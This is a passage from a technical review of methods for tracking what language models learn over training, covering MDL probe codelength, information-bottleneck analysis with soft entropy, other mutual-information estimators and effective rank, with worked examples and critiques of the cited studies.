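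The variational code does this explicitly, by adding the cost of sending the probe's weights. The two sides agree in advance on a prior distribution $\alpha$ for the weights. Training then produces a distribution $\beta$ instead of a single value for each weight, and the codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[-\log_2 p_w(y_j \mid x_j)\right]$$

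The divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the weights $w$, and the sum is the number needed to encode the labels given those weights. More precise weights need more bits. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs 3.3 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it needs 1.2 bits, and a weight that keeps its prior distribution needs none. Training minimises the whole expression, so the probe uses an extra weight only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to encode.

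In the online code, the sender never transmits the weights. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure, then split the labels into blocks. The first block goes out at the full cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

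where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of a probe trained on them. For example, take 1,000 binary labels, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, and two checkpoints A and B:

| Block | Labels already available for training | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| Labels 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 bits | 100 × 0.35 = 35 bits |
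| Labels 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 bits | 200 × 0.3 = 60 bits |
| Labels 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.3 = 180 bits | 600 × 0.3 = 180 bits |
| Total | | 420 bits | 375 bits |

The final loss is 0.3 bits per label at both checkpoints. The 45-bit difference comes entirely from the second and third blocks, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn at checkpoint B. The information is easier to extract at that checkpoint, even though a conventional probe trained on the full set might score the same at both.

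Subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the labels separates the bits due to learning from the bits due to the remaining errors. If that loss is also 0.3 bits per label here, the errors account for 300 bits at both checkpoints, and the bits due to learning fall from 120 to 75.

The online code is easier to implement because it uses an ordinary probe. Voita and Titov trained ten probes on growing portions of the data, from 0.1% to 50%. These portions add up to about 100%, so training every probe for one pass takes about as many examples as one pass over the full training set. However, the number of labels and the block sizes have to stay fixed across checkpoints. With more labels, learning accounts for a smaller share of the total codelength, and the codelength per label approaches the loss of the best probe in the family.

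The compression score is a useful check. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe, divided by the codelength. The score is 2.4 for checkpoint A and 2.7 for checkpoint B. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) shuffled the labels at random and found that every score fell below 1. Sending the labels with the probe therefore took more bits than sending them directly, presumably because the probe had learned accidental patterns and gave high probability to wrong labels in the next block.

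### Codelength and accuracy on finished models

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using real part-of-speech tags and the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. On the word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. When they varied the size of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

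The variational code also shows how the probe's size contributes to the codelength. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and training removed units that took more bits to describe than they saved in encoding the tags. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

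Codelength was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher for the first contextual layer than for the second (97.48% to 97.31%), but with another seed the second layer was ahead (97.48% to 97.38%). The first layer's codelength was clearly shorter with all five seeds.

The most relevant test for work on checkpoints compares ELMo with a copy whose weights above the embedding layer are random. A part-of-speech probe on the first contextual layer scored 97.8% on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one, but the online code was 53% longer for the random network (294 kilobits, compared with 192). The copy kept its trained word embeddings, so a fully untrained model would probably do worse.

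The two codes sometimes disagree. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with the random network (54.3 kilobits) than with the trained one (56.8 kilobits). The online code was shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits) than with the random one (65 kilobits). A small difference between checkpoints on a single code is therefore not enough to show that what the model has learned has changed.

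### Codelength over a training run

The most detailed application to checkpoints is *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023). The team studied five BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and trained for 2 million steps. The earliest public checkpoint after the start was at step 20,000, when the models had already learned most of what the probes could detect, so the team trained its own copies from the same starting weights and saved 29 more checkpoints from the early steps. In total, it probed 290 models on nine tasks, from parts of speech to question answering. The linear probes could draw on all layers and used the variational code. The team reported each codelength as a percentage of its value at step 0.

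Most tasks improved steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, in the first 0.5% of training. The team measured performance with F1, which balances missed labels against false ones. Parts of speech and document topics reached more than 90% of their final F1 by about step 10,000. Grammatical dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000, and name recognition continued to improve after that. Much of the late gain came from open-ended classes such as people and organisations, presumably because new names kept appearing in the training data.

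Codelength followed the same broad course but kept falling after F1 levelled off. The codelength for parts of speech was still shrinking after step 10,000. Coreference, question answering and inference between sentences showed little gain in F1, but their codelengths also kept falling. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the representations keep changing after performance levels off.

F1 may not be the right comparison, though. It depends only on which label the probe ranks first, so it stays the same if the probe becomes more confident in answers that were already correct. The probe's ordinary test loss and the codelength would both fall. To show that the codelength adds information beyond the test loss, a researcher would have to plot one against the other, or separately report the number of bits needed to encode the weights and the number needed to encode the labels.

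The result for question answering is particularly hard to interpret, because the linear probe's F1 stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, show that part of a codelength can be misleading. They computed online codes for separate RoBERTa models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. The part that measures how much the probe has to learn was generally lowest for untrained models, since a probe has little to learn when it can extract almost nothing. On many tasks, though not all, this part fell again with enough training text. The total codelength was a more sensible measure, and most of its reduction came within the first 100 million words, much like the improvement in conventional probe scores on the same tasks.

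Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the probes' weights. A linear probe picks out a subspace, a small set of directions in which the labels are easiest to tell apart. The angle between two such subspaces is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are orthogonal. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the angle was around 45° during the steep phase and 5–20° at the end of training. The later checkpoints are on average about a hundred times further apart in training steps, so the change per step slowed much more than the change between checkpoints. Models with different seeds had angles above 80° at the same step, even though their scores were similar.

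The layers most useful to the probes also changed during training, which neither F1 nor codelength alone would have shown. Between steps 100 and 1,000, these layers were in the lower half of the model for all tasks. They moved upwards until about step 10,000 and then differed by task, with lower layers most useful for topics and higher layers for sentiment and inference.

The team also fine-tuned whole models from five checkpoints, as a check that did not depend on linear probes. Performance on most tasks again improved the most between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Models fine-tuned from step 20,000 mostly reached 90% of the final performance, but those from step 5,000 mostly did not.

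The codelengths that van der Wal and colleagues later computed for small Pythia models also levelled off around step 10,000, as in BERT, but after far more data. By that step, a Pythia model has processed about 21 billion tokens, compared with 133 million for BERT by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' count. Other recent papers, including *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), have used codelength on finished models.

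### When the loss changes and the codelength does not

A model can keep improving while its codelength stays flat. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models that predict text better also contain more linguistic structure. One of their models was CoVe, a small network trained to translate English into German. They repeatedly removed some of its weights and retrained the rest from their original starting values, producing a series of models with different losses. Overall, models with a higher loss had lower probe scores, but among the better models they found no significant relationship between loss and probe score on any of four linguistic tasks.

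They suspected that the better models contained more information than the probe needed, so they tried the online code, which also reflects how hard the information is to extract. But on the phrase-labelling task, codelengths were indistinguishable for models with cross-entropies from 1.9 to 2.5, a wider range than the one in which the conventional scores were flat. Only models with higher losses had clearly longer codes.

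These were pruned translation models, not checkpoints from one training run, and the team computed codelengths for only one task. CoVe's representations also include fixed word vectors that pruning did not change, which may have hidden some of the differences. Still, a model can get much better at its training task by improving on vocabulary, facts or style without making phrase labels easier to extract. A researcher who tracked only the codelength for phrase labels would then see one long stage while the loss fell steadily.

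### What codelength shares with accuracy

Someone still has to choose the property and label the text, as with a conventional probe. The result can also depend on the probe family. Voita and Titov's ten settings all used networks with one or two hidden layers, so their stable results do not show that linear and nonlinear probes would agree. If a model gradually turned a nonlinear pattern, such as whether two activations differ, into a linear one, the linear codelength would fall sharply, suggesting a distinct stage of training, while the nonlinear codelength might barely change.

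Codelength also provides no evidence that the model uses the property. At step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, He and colleagues' probe succeeded, but the model chose the correct verb no more often than chance. A short codelength at that step would have correctly shown that the representation encoded the property, but it could have misled a reader about the model's behaviour.

To test whether BERT uses linguistic properties, Nikoulina and colleagues removed them from its representations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then retrained only the output layer and measured how much worse the model predicted missing words. To vary how much information they removed, they also built artificial tag sets by repeatedly merging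 the two rarest tags. The loss increased more when the tags accounted for a larger share of the text's entropy. The increase may overstate how much the model relies on the tags, because deleting a direction also deletes anything else the model stores along it.

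## Mutual information between inputs, representations and next tokens

A probe needs a labelled property, whether it is scored by accuracy or codelength. Researchers can also estimate the mutual information between a representation and the tokens the model has just read, and between the representation and the tokens that come next. They can track both estimates across checkpoints without annotating anything, because the text already contains these tokens.

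An information plane plots a representation's mutual information with the input on the horizontal axis and its mutual information with the output on the vertical axis. Each checkpoint is a point on the plane, and the checkpoints from a training run form a path.

### The information bottleneck

The theory behind the plot starts from the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the output and $Z$ the representation. The best representation minimises

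$$\mathcal F = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

The first term penalizes information that the representation keeps about the input, the second rewards information about the output, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When $\beta$ is 0, the best representation maps every input to the same point. As $\beta$ grows, the best representation keeps more of the information in the input that helps predict the output.

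Suppose the input is "the", "a", "she" or "they" with equal probability, and that a noun always follows the first two and a verb always follows the last two. A representation that identifies the word has 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about whether a noun or a verb follows. A representation that records only whether the word is an article or a pronoun has 1 bit about each. With $\beta = 2$, identifying the word scores 0, recording only article or pronoun scores −1 and keeping nothing scores 0, so recording only article or pronoun is best because it has the lowest score. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so keeping nothing is best.

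In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this idea to neural networks and predicted that training has two phases. Representations first gain information about the output (the fitting phase), then lose information about the input that does not help predict the output (the compression phase). On the information plane, the path climbs and then turns left. Tishby and Zaslavsky expected compression to begin when the training error levels off and to produce representations that work well on new data.

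### The dispute over compression

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, reported both phases in small feed-forward networks. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each activation into bins, treated a layer's list of bin numbers as a single symbol, and counted how often each symbol occurred.

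The choice of bins matters a great deal because the true $I(X;Z)$ never changes during training as long as the network keeps its inputs distinct. Mutual information was a poor score for probes for the same reason. For continuous inputs, the true value is also infinite. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explain that finite values on an information plane generally depend on an additional choice, such as bins, added noise or a kernel.

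Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed that this choice can create the compression phase. The networks in the original study used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Many other networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A single unit is enough to show the difference. Take an input $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, multiply it by a weight $w$, apply one of the two functions, and sort the results into bins 0.2 wide:

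| Weight $w$ | Estimated information, tanh | Estimated information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3.0 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 100 | 1.1 bits | 5.5 bits |

The unit has the same true information about $x$ in all three rows of a column. With tanh, the estimate rises as the activations spread over more bins, then falls as large weights push nearly all of them into the two outermost bins. With ReLU, the estimate keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues likewise found that whole networks with tanh compressed, while those with linear units or activation functions that level off on only one side did not.

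Two further results count against the original theory. It attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, but Saxe and colleagues obtained the same paths when they used all the data at every step. In tasks they built with partly irrelevant input, the networks compressed the irrelevant part during fitting, not in a separate phase afterwards, and their total information about the input could rise throughout.

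Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues raised a related objection in 2019. They argued that the estimate falls in a deterministic network because activations cluster, so compression is a change in geometry. As the activations for similar inputs move closer together, more of them share a bin, although the activations remain distinct. This clustering may still be worth measuring, since a later layer with limited precision may treat tightly clustered vectors as the same.

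### The soft-entropy estimator

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies the information plane to large language models. Binning every activation separately would have needed far too much memory, because the largest model in the study has 64 layers with 5,120 activations per token, and using 50 bins would multiply the stored data by 50. Clustering the vectors needs less memory but requires a separate clustering run for each layer of each checkpoint.

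They instead used a method called soft entropy, which Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, had developed with Kenny Smith. It works as follows:

1. Run the checkpoint on a sample of text and take the vector for every token at every layer. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw $n$ random directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$, called anchors here, evenly from the surface of a sphere. The team used 100.
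3. Compute the cosine between each vector $z$ and each anchor, divide by a temperature $\varepsilon$, and apply softmax. Each vector then has a set of weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the nearest anchors:

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)}$$

4. Average the weights over all tokens to get one distribution per layer.
5. Compute the entropy of this distribution, divide by $\log n$ so that the maximum is 1, and average over layers. This gives $\mathcal H(Z)$.
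6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 using only the vectors for one token, say every occurrence of "cat". Do this for each token in turn, average the results in proportion to how often each token occurs, and subtract:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathcal H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,\mathcal H(Z\mid X=x)$$

Step 6 groups the same vectors by the next token to measure their information about the output. Conklin and colleagues call information about the input "complexity" and information about the output "expressivity".

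A small example uses two-dimensional vectors, four anchors pointing right, up, left and down, and a temperature of 0.5. All vectors for "cat" point right, all vectors for "dog" point left, and the two words are equally common. A vector for "cat" has weights of 0.78, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10 on the four anchors, with an entropy of 1.05 bits. A vector for "dog" has the same weights with right and left swapped, and so the same entropy. Averaging the two sets of weights gives an entropy of 1.74 bits. The estimated information is the difference between 1.74 and 1.05, which is 0.69 bits, or 0.34 after dividing by the maximum of 2 bits.

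The true answer is 1 bit, because the direction always identifies the word. The estimate is lower because it equals the mutual information between the word and an anchor drawn at random according to the weights. That random draw adds the noise that makes the result finite, but it also limits the estimate. With 100 anchors, the estimate can't exceed 6.6 bits per layer, whereas identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. Soft entropy thus measures how well tokens can be told apart by the directions of their vectors at a limited resolution. If the estimate of $I(X;Z)$ falls, the vectors of different tokens overlap more at that resolution, but the network may not have lost any information.

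The temperature controls how evenly each vector's weight is spread across the anchors. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and with 5,120 activations a typical cosine between them is about 0.014, so at a temperature of 0.5 every vector would have nearly equal weights on all anchors. Conklin and colleagues therefore scale the temperature with the number of activations $d$, setting it to roughly $1/\sqrt{2d\ln n}$, which is about 0.005 here. This makes models of different widths more comparable.

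A language model's input is the whole passage so far, and most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore group vectors by the last one, two, three or four tokens for the input, and by the same number of following tokens for the output. Most estimates come from 10,000 texts of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each estimate takes 10 to 70 minutes on two to eight H100 processors. The team says the values are useful for comparing models on the same sample, but not for measuring the true entropy of a model's representations.

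The estimator ignores the length of a vector, which may encode how common a word is. In his thesis, Conklin checked it on normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, and its estimates were close to the exact entropy. But a model's activations form more complicated shapes than the single cloud of a normal distribution. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), by another team, applies the method to a different kind of network but does not retest the results on language models.

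### Paths through pretraining

The main evidence on training comes from the public checkpoints of the OLMo2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose at first. It then held steady while information about the current token fell slowly for most of the run. The shift between these two phases came as the loss on C4 began to flatten. The measure may therefore help identify stages of training, because it changes most visibly where the loss changes little.

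Conklin and colleagues found the same shape of path with 50 anchors, with two other collections of text, and when they gave rare and common tokens equal weight. These checks show that the shape is stable for this estimator, but they don't test whether another estimator would produce it, which was the issue in the dispute over tanh networks.

The two-phase path is also far from universal:

| Model | What happened after the initial expansion |
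|---|---|
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | compressed, like the 7-billion model |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | compressed for most of the run |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | oscillated and slowly lost ground |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | some compression, but without the gains of the larger OLMo2 models |
| SmolLM2, two smaller sizes | little compression, with no checkpoints from early training |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | still expanding late in training |
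| Pythia, 1.4 billion | compressed |

The ratio of expressivity to complexity rose in the larger OLMo2 models and drifted down in the smallest one. These results suggest that small models struggle to compress, and Conklin and colleagues propose that the number of parameters a model needs depends on the complexity of its data. In Pythia, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed and the 6.9-billion-parameter model did not. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's training set of 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of what the smallest OLMo2 model received, which was small enough for the smaller model to compress but too small for the larger one to finish expanding.

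This explanation is plausible, but the team offered it after seeing the results, and it could fit almost any outcome because it requires a model to be both large enough for its data and trained for long enough. A fairer test would be to train several model sizes on the same text for much longer than Pythia was trained. Repeated runs would also help, because each row of the table describes one run per size.

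Conklin's thesis includes repeated runs, but the relevant result concerns the total entropy of the representations, not their information about the input. In five runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, measured on 256,000 Wikipedia sentences, the representations contracted briefly within the first 1,000 steps, expanded as they began to separate different tokens, and contracted again late in training. Five runs of BERT showed no overall contraction, though BERT's public checkpoints are too far apart to show a brief early one. BERT's vectors for different tokens separated quickly during the first 100,000 steps and then began to overlap, while its vectors for different two- and three-token sequences became easier to separate.

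### Wider contexts and rare sequences

The path also changes with the number of tokens used to group the vectors. With single tokens, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model lost information about its input but not about its output. With three or four tokens, it lost both together, and the two quantities were closer to equal. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because preceding and following text come from the same distribution, so at the level of a phrase a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

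Rare sequences provide another explanation. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred exactly once, each group in step 6 would contain a single vector. The conditional entropy would then be the average entropy of one vector's weights, like the 1.05 bits for "cat", whether the vectors were grouped by preceding or following tokens. Complexity and expressivity would therefore be identical at every checkpoint, even in an untrained network, and would rise and fall together. Real text has some repeated sequences, so the effect is weaker, but it pushes the results in the direction the team observed.

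Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the four-token estimates are noisy, and they rely mainly on shorter sequences, for which the estimates begin to settle by 5,000 texts. They compare the OLMo2 sizes using three-token sequences. Randomly reassigning the sequences to vectors would show how much of an estimate comes from small groups, because any information that remained would be spurious.

The same caution applies to their breakdown of what a model encodes. The information about the last two tokens equals the information about the current token plus whatever the previous token adds:

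$$I(Z;x_t,x_{t-1}) = I(Z;x_t) + I(Z;x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$$

Subtracting each estimate from the next gives the contribution of each additional token. Most of the measured information in the OLMo2 models concerns the last four tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a larger share concerns the current token and a smaller share concerns the context than in the larger models. Small groups inflate the contribution of longer sequences, so the comparison between model sizes is more reliable than the shares themselves.

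### Is the compression optimal?

*Learning is Forgetting* concludes that models approach an optimal compression of their training data, the best trade-off that the information bottleneck allows. In a companion article, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes this bound as the frontier, the highest expressivity possible at a given complexity.

The bound that the paper plots is much simpler. It is the diagonal line where $I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)$, and the measure of optimality is the ratio

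$$\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

which equals 1 on the line. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that the line is generally looser than the true frontier. The line follows from the data processing inequality: a representation computed from the input alone cannot have more information about the output than about the input. A representation can reach it only if everything it keeps about the input is also information about the output, with nothing left over.

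If the expected type of word in the four-word example follows only 90% of the time, a representation of the word's class still has 1 bit of information about the input, but only 0.53 bits about the output. No representation can have more information about the output than the input itself has, which is also 0.53 bits. This representation is therefore optimal, but its ratio is 0.53, well below the line.

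A blurrier representation that records the class correctly only 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of information about the input and 0.32 about the output, which is again the best possible for that amount of input information. The ratio, which cannot exceed 0.64 in this example, has risen to 0.60 even though both representations lie on the true frontier and the second has lost useful information. A rising ratio therefore does not prove that a model is getting closer to the frontier.

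In real text the next token is far less predictable from the current one than in this example, so the gap is probably large. Conklin and colleagues could compute the frontier only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, using an iterative method and 300,000 sentences. They found that it levels off at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. No finished model had a token-level complexity above 0.15, so they treated the frontier as a straight line before the point where it levels off. But the location of that point does not show that the frontier is straight before it. The two figures also come from different methods, one from counts of tokens and the other from blurred vectors.

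The line is not a strict limit when $X$ is just the last few tokens, because the model computes its representation from the whole preceding passage, and earlier tokens can help predict the next one. In principle, a representation could have more information about the next token than about the current one. Some of the four-token estimates for finished models cross the line, which the paper attributes to noise.

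The checkpoints do support the claim that, in the two larger OLMo2 models, the directions of the vectors become less specific to the current token during training while remaining about as informative about the next token. That would be interesting even if neither model were near an optimum.

### Correlations across finished models

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families, which is a separate kind of evidence from the paths through training. They estimated each model's information on C4 and correlated it with the model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The correlations compare ranks, and the first three use single tokens:

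| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (information about the current token) | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Expressivity (information about the next token) | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 | below 0.001 |

For the last row, the team used prompts that each had two answers, one that human raters preferred and one they rejected. The team grouped the vectors by which kind of answer they came from, and otherwise followed the same procedure.

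Better models thus had less information about the current token relative to their information about the next. The ratio accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank, which is notable because it was computed on ordinary web text rather than the benchmarks. However, models from one family share much of their data and design, so the 47 models are not independent and the p-values are too low. The team also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but these don't account for the quality and quantity of the training data, which could improve both the ratio and the scores.

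The preference result has a more ordinary explanation. The team notes that the preferred answers in this data are often the more relevant or correct ones. A model whose vectors separate good answers from bad ones therefore has an ability close to what the benchmarks test. Results on individual benchmarks fit this explanation. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, preference information predicted scores (0.39) but the ratio did not (0.07). Further training after pretraining consistently increased preference information in Llama models and Gemma 3, but not in earlier versions of Gemma.

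These results don't show that checkpoints with higher ratios are better than others from the same run. Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could stop training when the ratio no longer improves, or use it to choose a checkpoint, but they leave testing this to future work. The ratio of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model drifted in the wrong direction for much of training, so the stopping rule would have ended that run early, whether or not the model was still improving.

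A comparison in Conklin's thesis controls for more by using 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. It correlates measures of their representations after pretraining with their accuracy after fine-tuning. Total entropy did not predict accuracy on either of the two tasks he highlights. The share of information about single tokens predicted accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (correlation 0.25), and the share about longer sequences predicted accuracy at judging whether one sentence entails another (0.41). This makes sense, since individual words often reveal the sentiment of a sentence. But the calculation counts five fine-tuned copies of each model as separate cases. With 25 cases instead of 125, a correlation of 0.25 would not be significant.

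### Other estimators

Averaging over layers, as soft entropy does here, hides where in the model the information is. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimated information about the next token separately for each layer, with a different method. They took the final vector from each of $N$ texts and computed the similarity of every pair with a Gaussian function, which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls as they move apart. This gives an $N \times N$ matrix, which they scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Its entropy comes from its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

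$$H(G) = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

If all the vectors are nearly identical, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0. A second matrix comes from the embeddings of the correct next tokens, and a third comes from multiplying the first two entry by entry and rescaling the result. The estimated mutual information is the sum of the entropies of the first two matrices minus the entropy of the third.

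Chang and colleagues followed four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, through fine-tuning on small tasks, not through pretraining. At each stage of fine-tuning, the estimated mutual information rose through the early layers, peaked before the last few layers and then fell. They call the peak a generalization ridge and suggest that the layers after it memorise patterns specific to the training data.

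The clearest figures come from GPT-2 Small on an artificial task, continuing a sequence of numbers in modular arithmetic. The accuracies show how often the model was right when the team read its answer from each layer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, all tests | Accuracy, familiar modulus | Accuracy, new moduli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.23 | 20.9% | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 53.4% | 56.9% |
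| 11 | 0.25 | 65.9% | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 71.6% | 93.2% | 50.0% |

From layer 10 to layer 12, the estimate fell by 93% while overall accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. Accuracy on new moduli fell by 7 points, a small drop compared with the estimate's.

The last estimate can't be the true mutual information. The familiar modulus is 13, so there are 13 possible answers, with an entropy of 3.7 bits if they are equally likely. A layer that yields the right answer 93% of the time must contain at least 3.1 bits of information about that answer. The figure of 0.02 more likely reflects the geometry of the vectors in the last layer. If they all point in similar directions, the Gaussian function treats them as nearly identical, even though the small differences between them determine the answer. Chang and colleagues obtained the same shape with two other similarity functions, but those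 could share this weakness.

Their intervention, which does not depend on any estimate of mutual information, is better evidence that late layers are more specialised. They froze the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and adjusted only how strongly each layer contributed. Adjusting it with examples from new moduli raised accuracy on new moduli from 39% to 65% but lowered accuracy on the familiar modulus from 100% to 72%. The last layers generally contributed less in models adjusted on new moduli than in models adjusted on familiar data.

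Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, avoid bins and similarity functions altogether. They train a linear decoder to recover the tokens of a text from its representation. If it recovers a proportion $P$ of them, and all tokens in a vocabulary of size $V$ are equally likely, the average information per token is at least

$$P\log_2(V-1) - H_b(P)$$

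where $H_b(P)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $P$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a recovery rate of 80%, this gives 11.8 bits. By comparison, the highest token-level complexity that Conklin and colleagues found, 0.15 of a maximum of 6.6 bits, is about 1 bit. The methods use different representations of the text, but most of the gap probably comes from the blur in soft entropy.

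This bound is too high because real tokens are not equally likely, and a decoder can recover many of them by guessing common words. It is still useful for comparing layers. Wang and colleagues found that in models that predict the next token, recovery improved with depth and then declined in the late layers, while models that fill in missing words kept more of the input. They tested only finished models, so it is unknown when in pretraining the late decline first appears.

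## Entropy of the representation spectrum

Soft entropy requires a record of which token each vector belongs to. Without that record, researchers can still measure how many directions a set of representations spreads over. They calculate this from the spectrum, a list of numbers showing how much the representations vary along each of their main directions. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed the spectrum through pretraining and found that the number of directions falls, rises and falls again while the loss declines almost steadily.

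### Effective rank

Take one vector from each of many passages, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix, and subtract the average row. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of this matrix measure the spread of the vectors along perpendicular axes, starting with the axis of greatest spread. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

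$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If all four singular values are 1, each share is 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats and the effective rank is 4. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the effective rank is 2.56. The ordinary rank, which counts the values above zero, is 4 in both cases.

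Roy and Vetterli defined the measure on singular values in 2007. Li and colleagues, who call it RankMe, use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead, as does *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026). These eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so their relative differences are larger. For example, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.56, while the corresponding eigenvalues, in the ratio 49:1:1:1, give 1.33. Effective ranks from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

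### The decay exponent and matrix-based entropy

Another way to summarise a spectrum is by how fast it decays. In many networks, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue roughly follows a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when $\alpha = 1$ and a hundredth when $\alpha = 2$. If a spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues follows the law exactly, its effective rank is about 180 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 5 for $\alpha = 2$. The exponent is convenient for comparing models of different widths because effective rank also depends on the number of eigenvalues. With 2,000 eigenvalues and $\alpha = 1$, the effective rank is about 277.

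Chang and colleagues computed matrix-based entropy from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, using a Gaussian function to measure similarity. If the matrix instead contains ordinary inner products of centred vectors, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a scaling factor. The entropy of the normalised eigenvalues is then the logarithm of the effective rank.

These quantities apply Shannon's entropy formula to the shares $p_i$, which describe how variance divides among axes, not how likely any token is. They therefore don't measure mutual information with an input or a label. Suppose a representation has two activations, each −1 or 1, and four equally likely inputs produce the four combinations. The representation carries 2 bits about the input, and its effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, is 2. Multiplying the first activation by 7 lowers the effective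 rank to 1.10, but the representation still carries 2 bits. Random noise spread evenly over 1,000 directions has an effective rank of 1,000 but carries no information about the input. Shuffling a data set's labels would destroy nearly all the information the representation carries about them but leave the spectrum unchanged.

### When a few directions dominate

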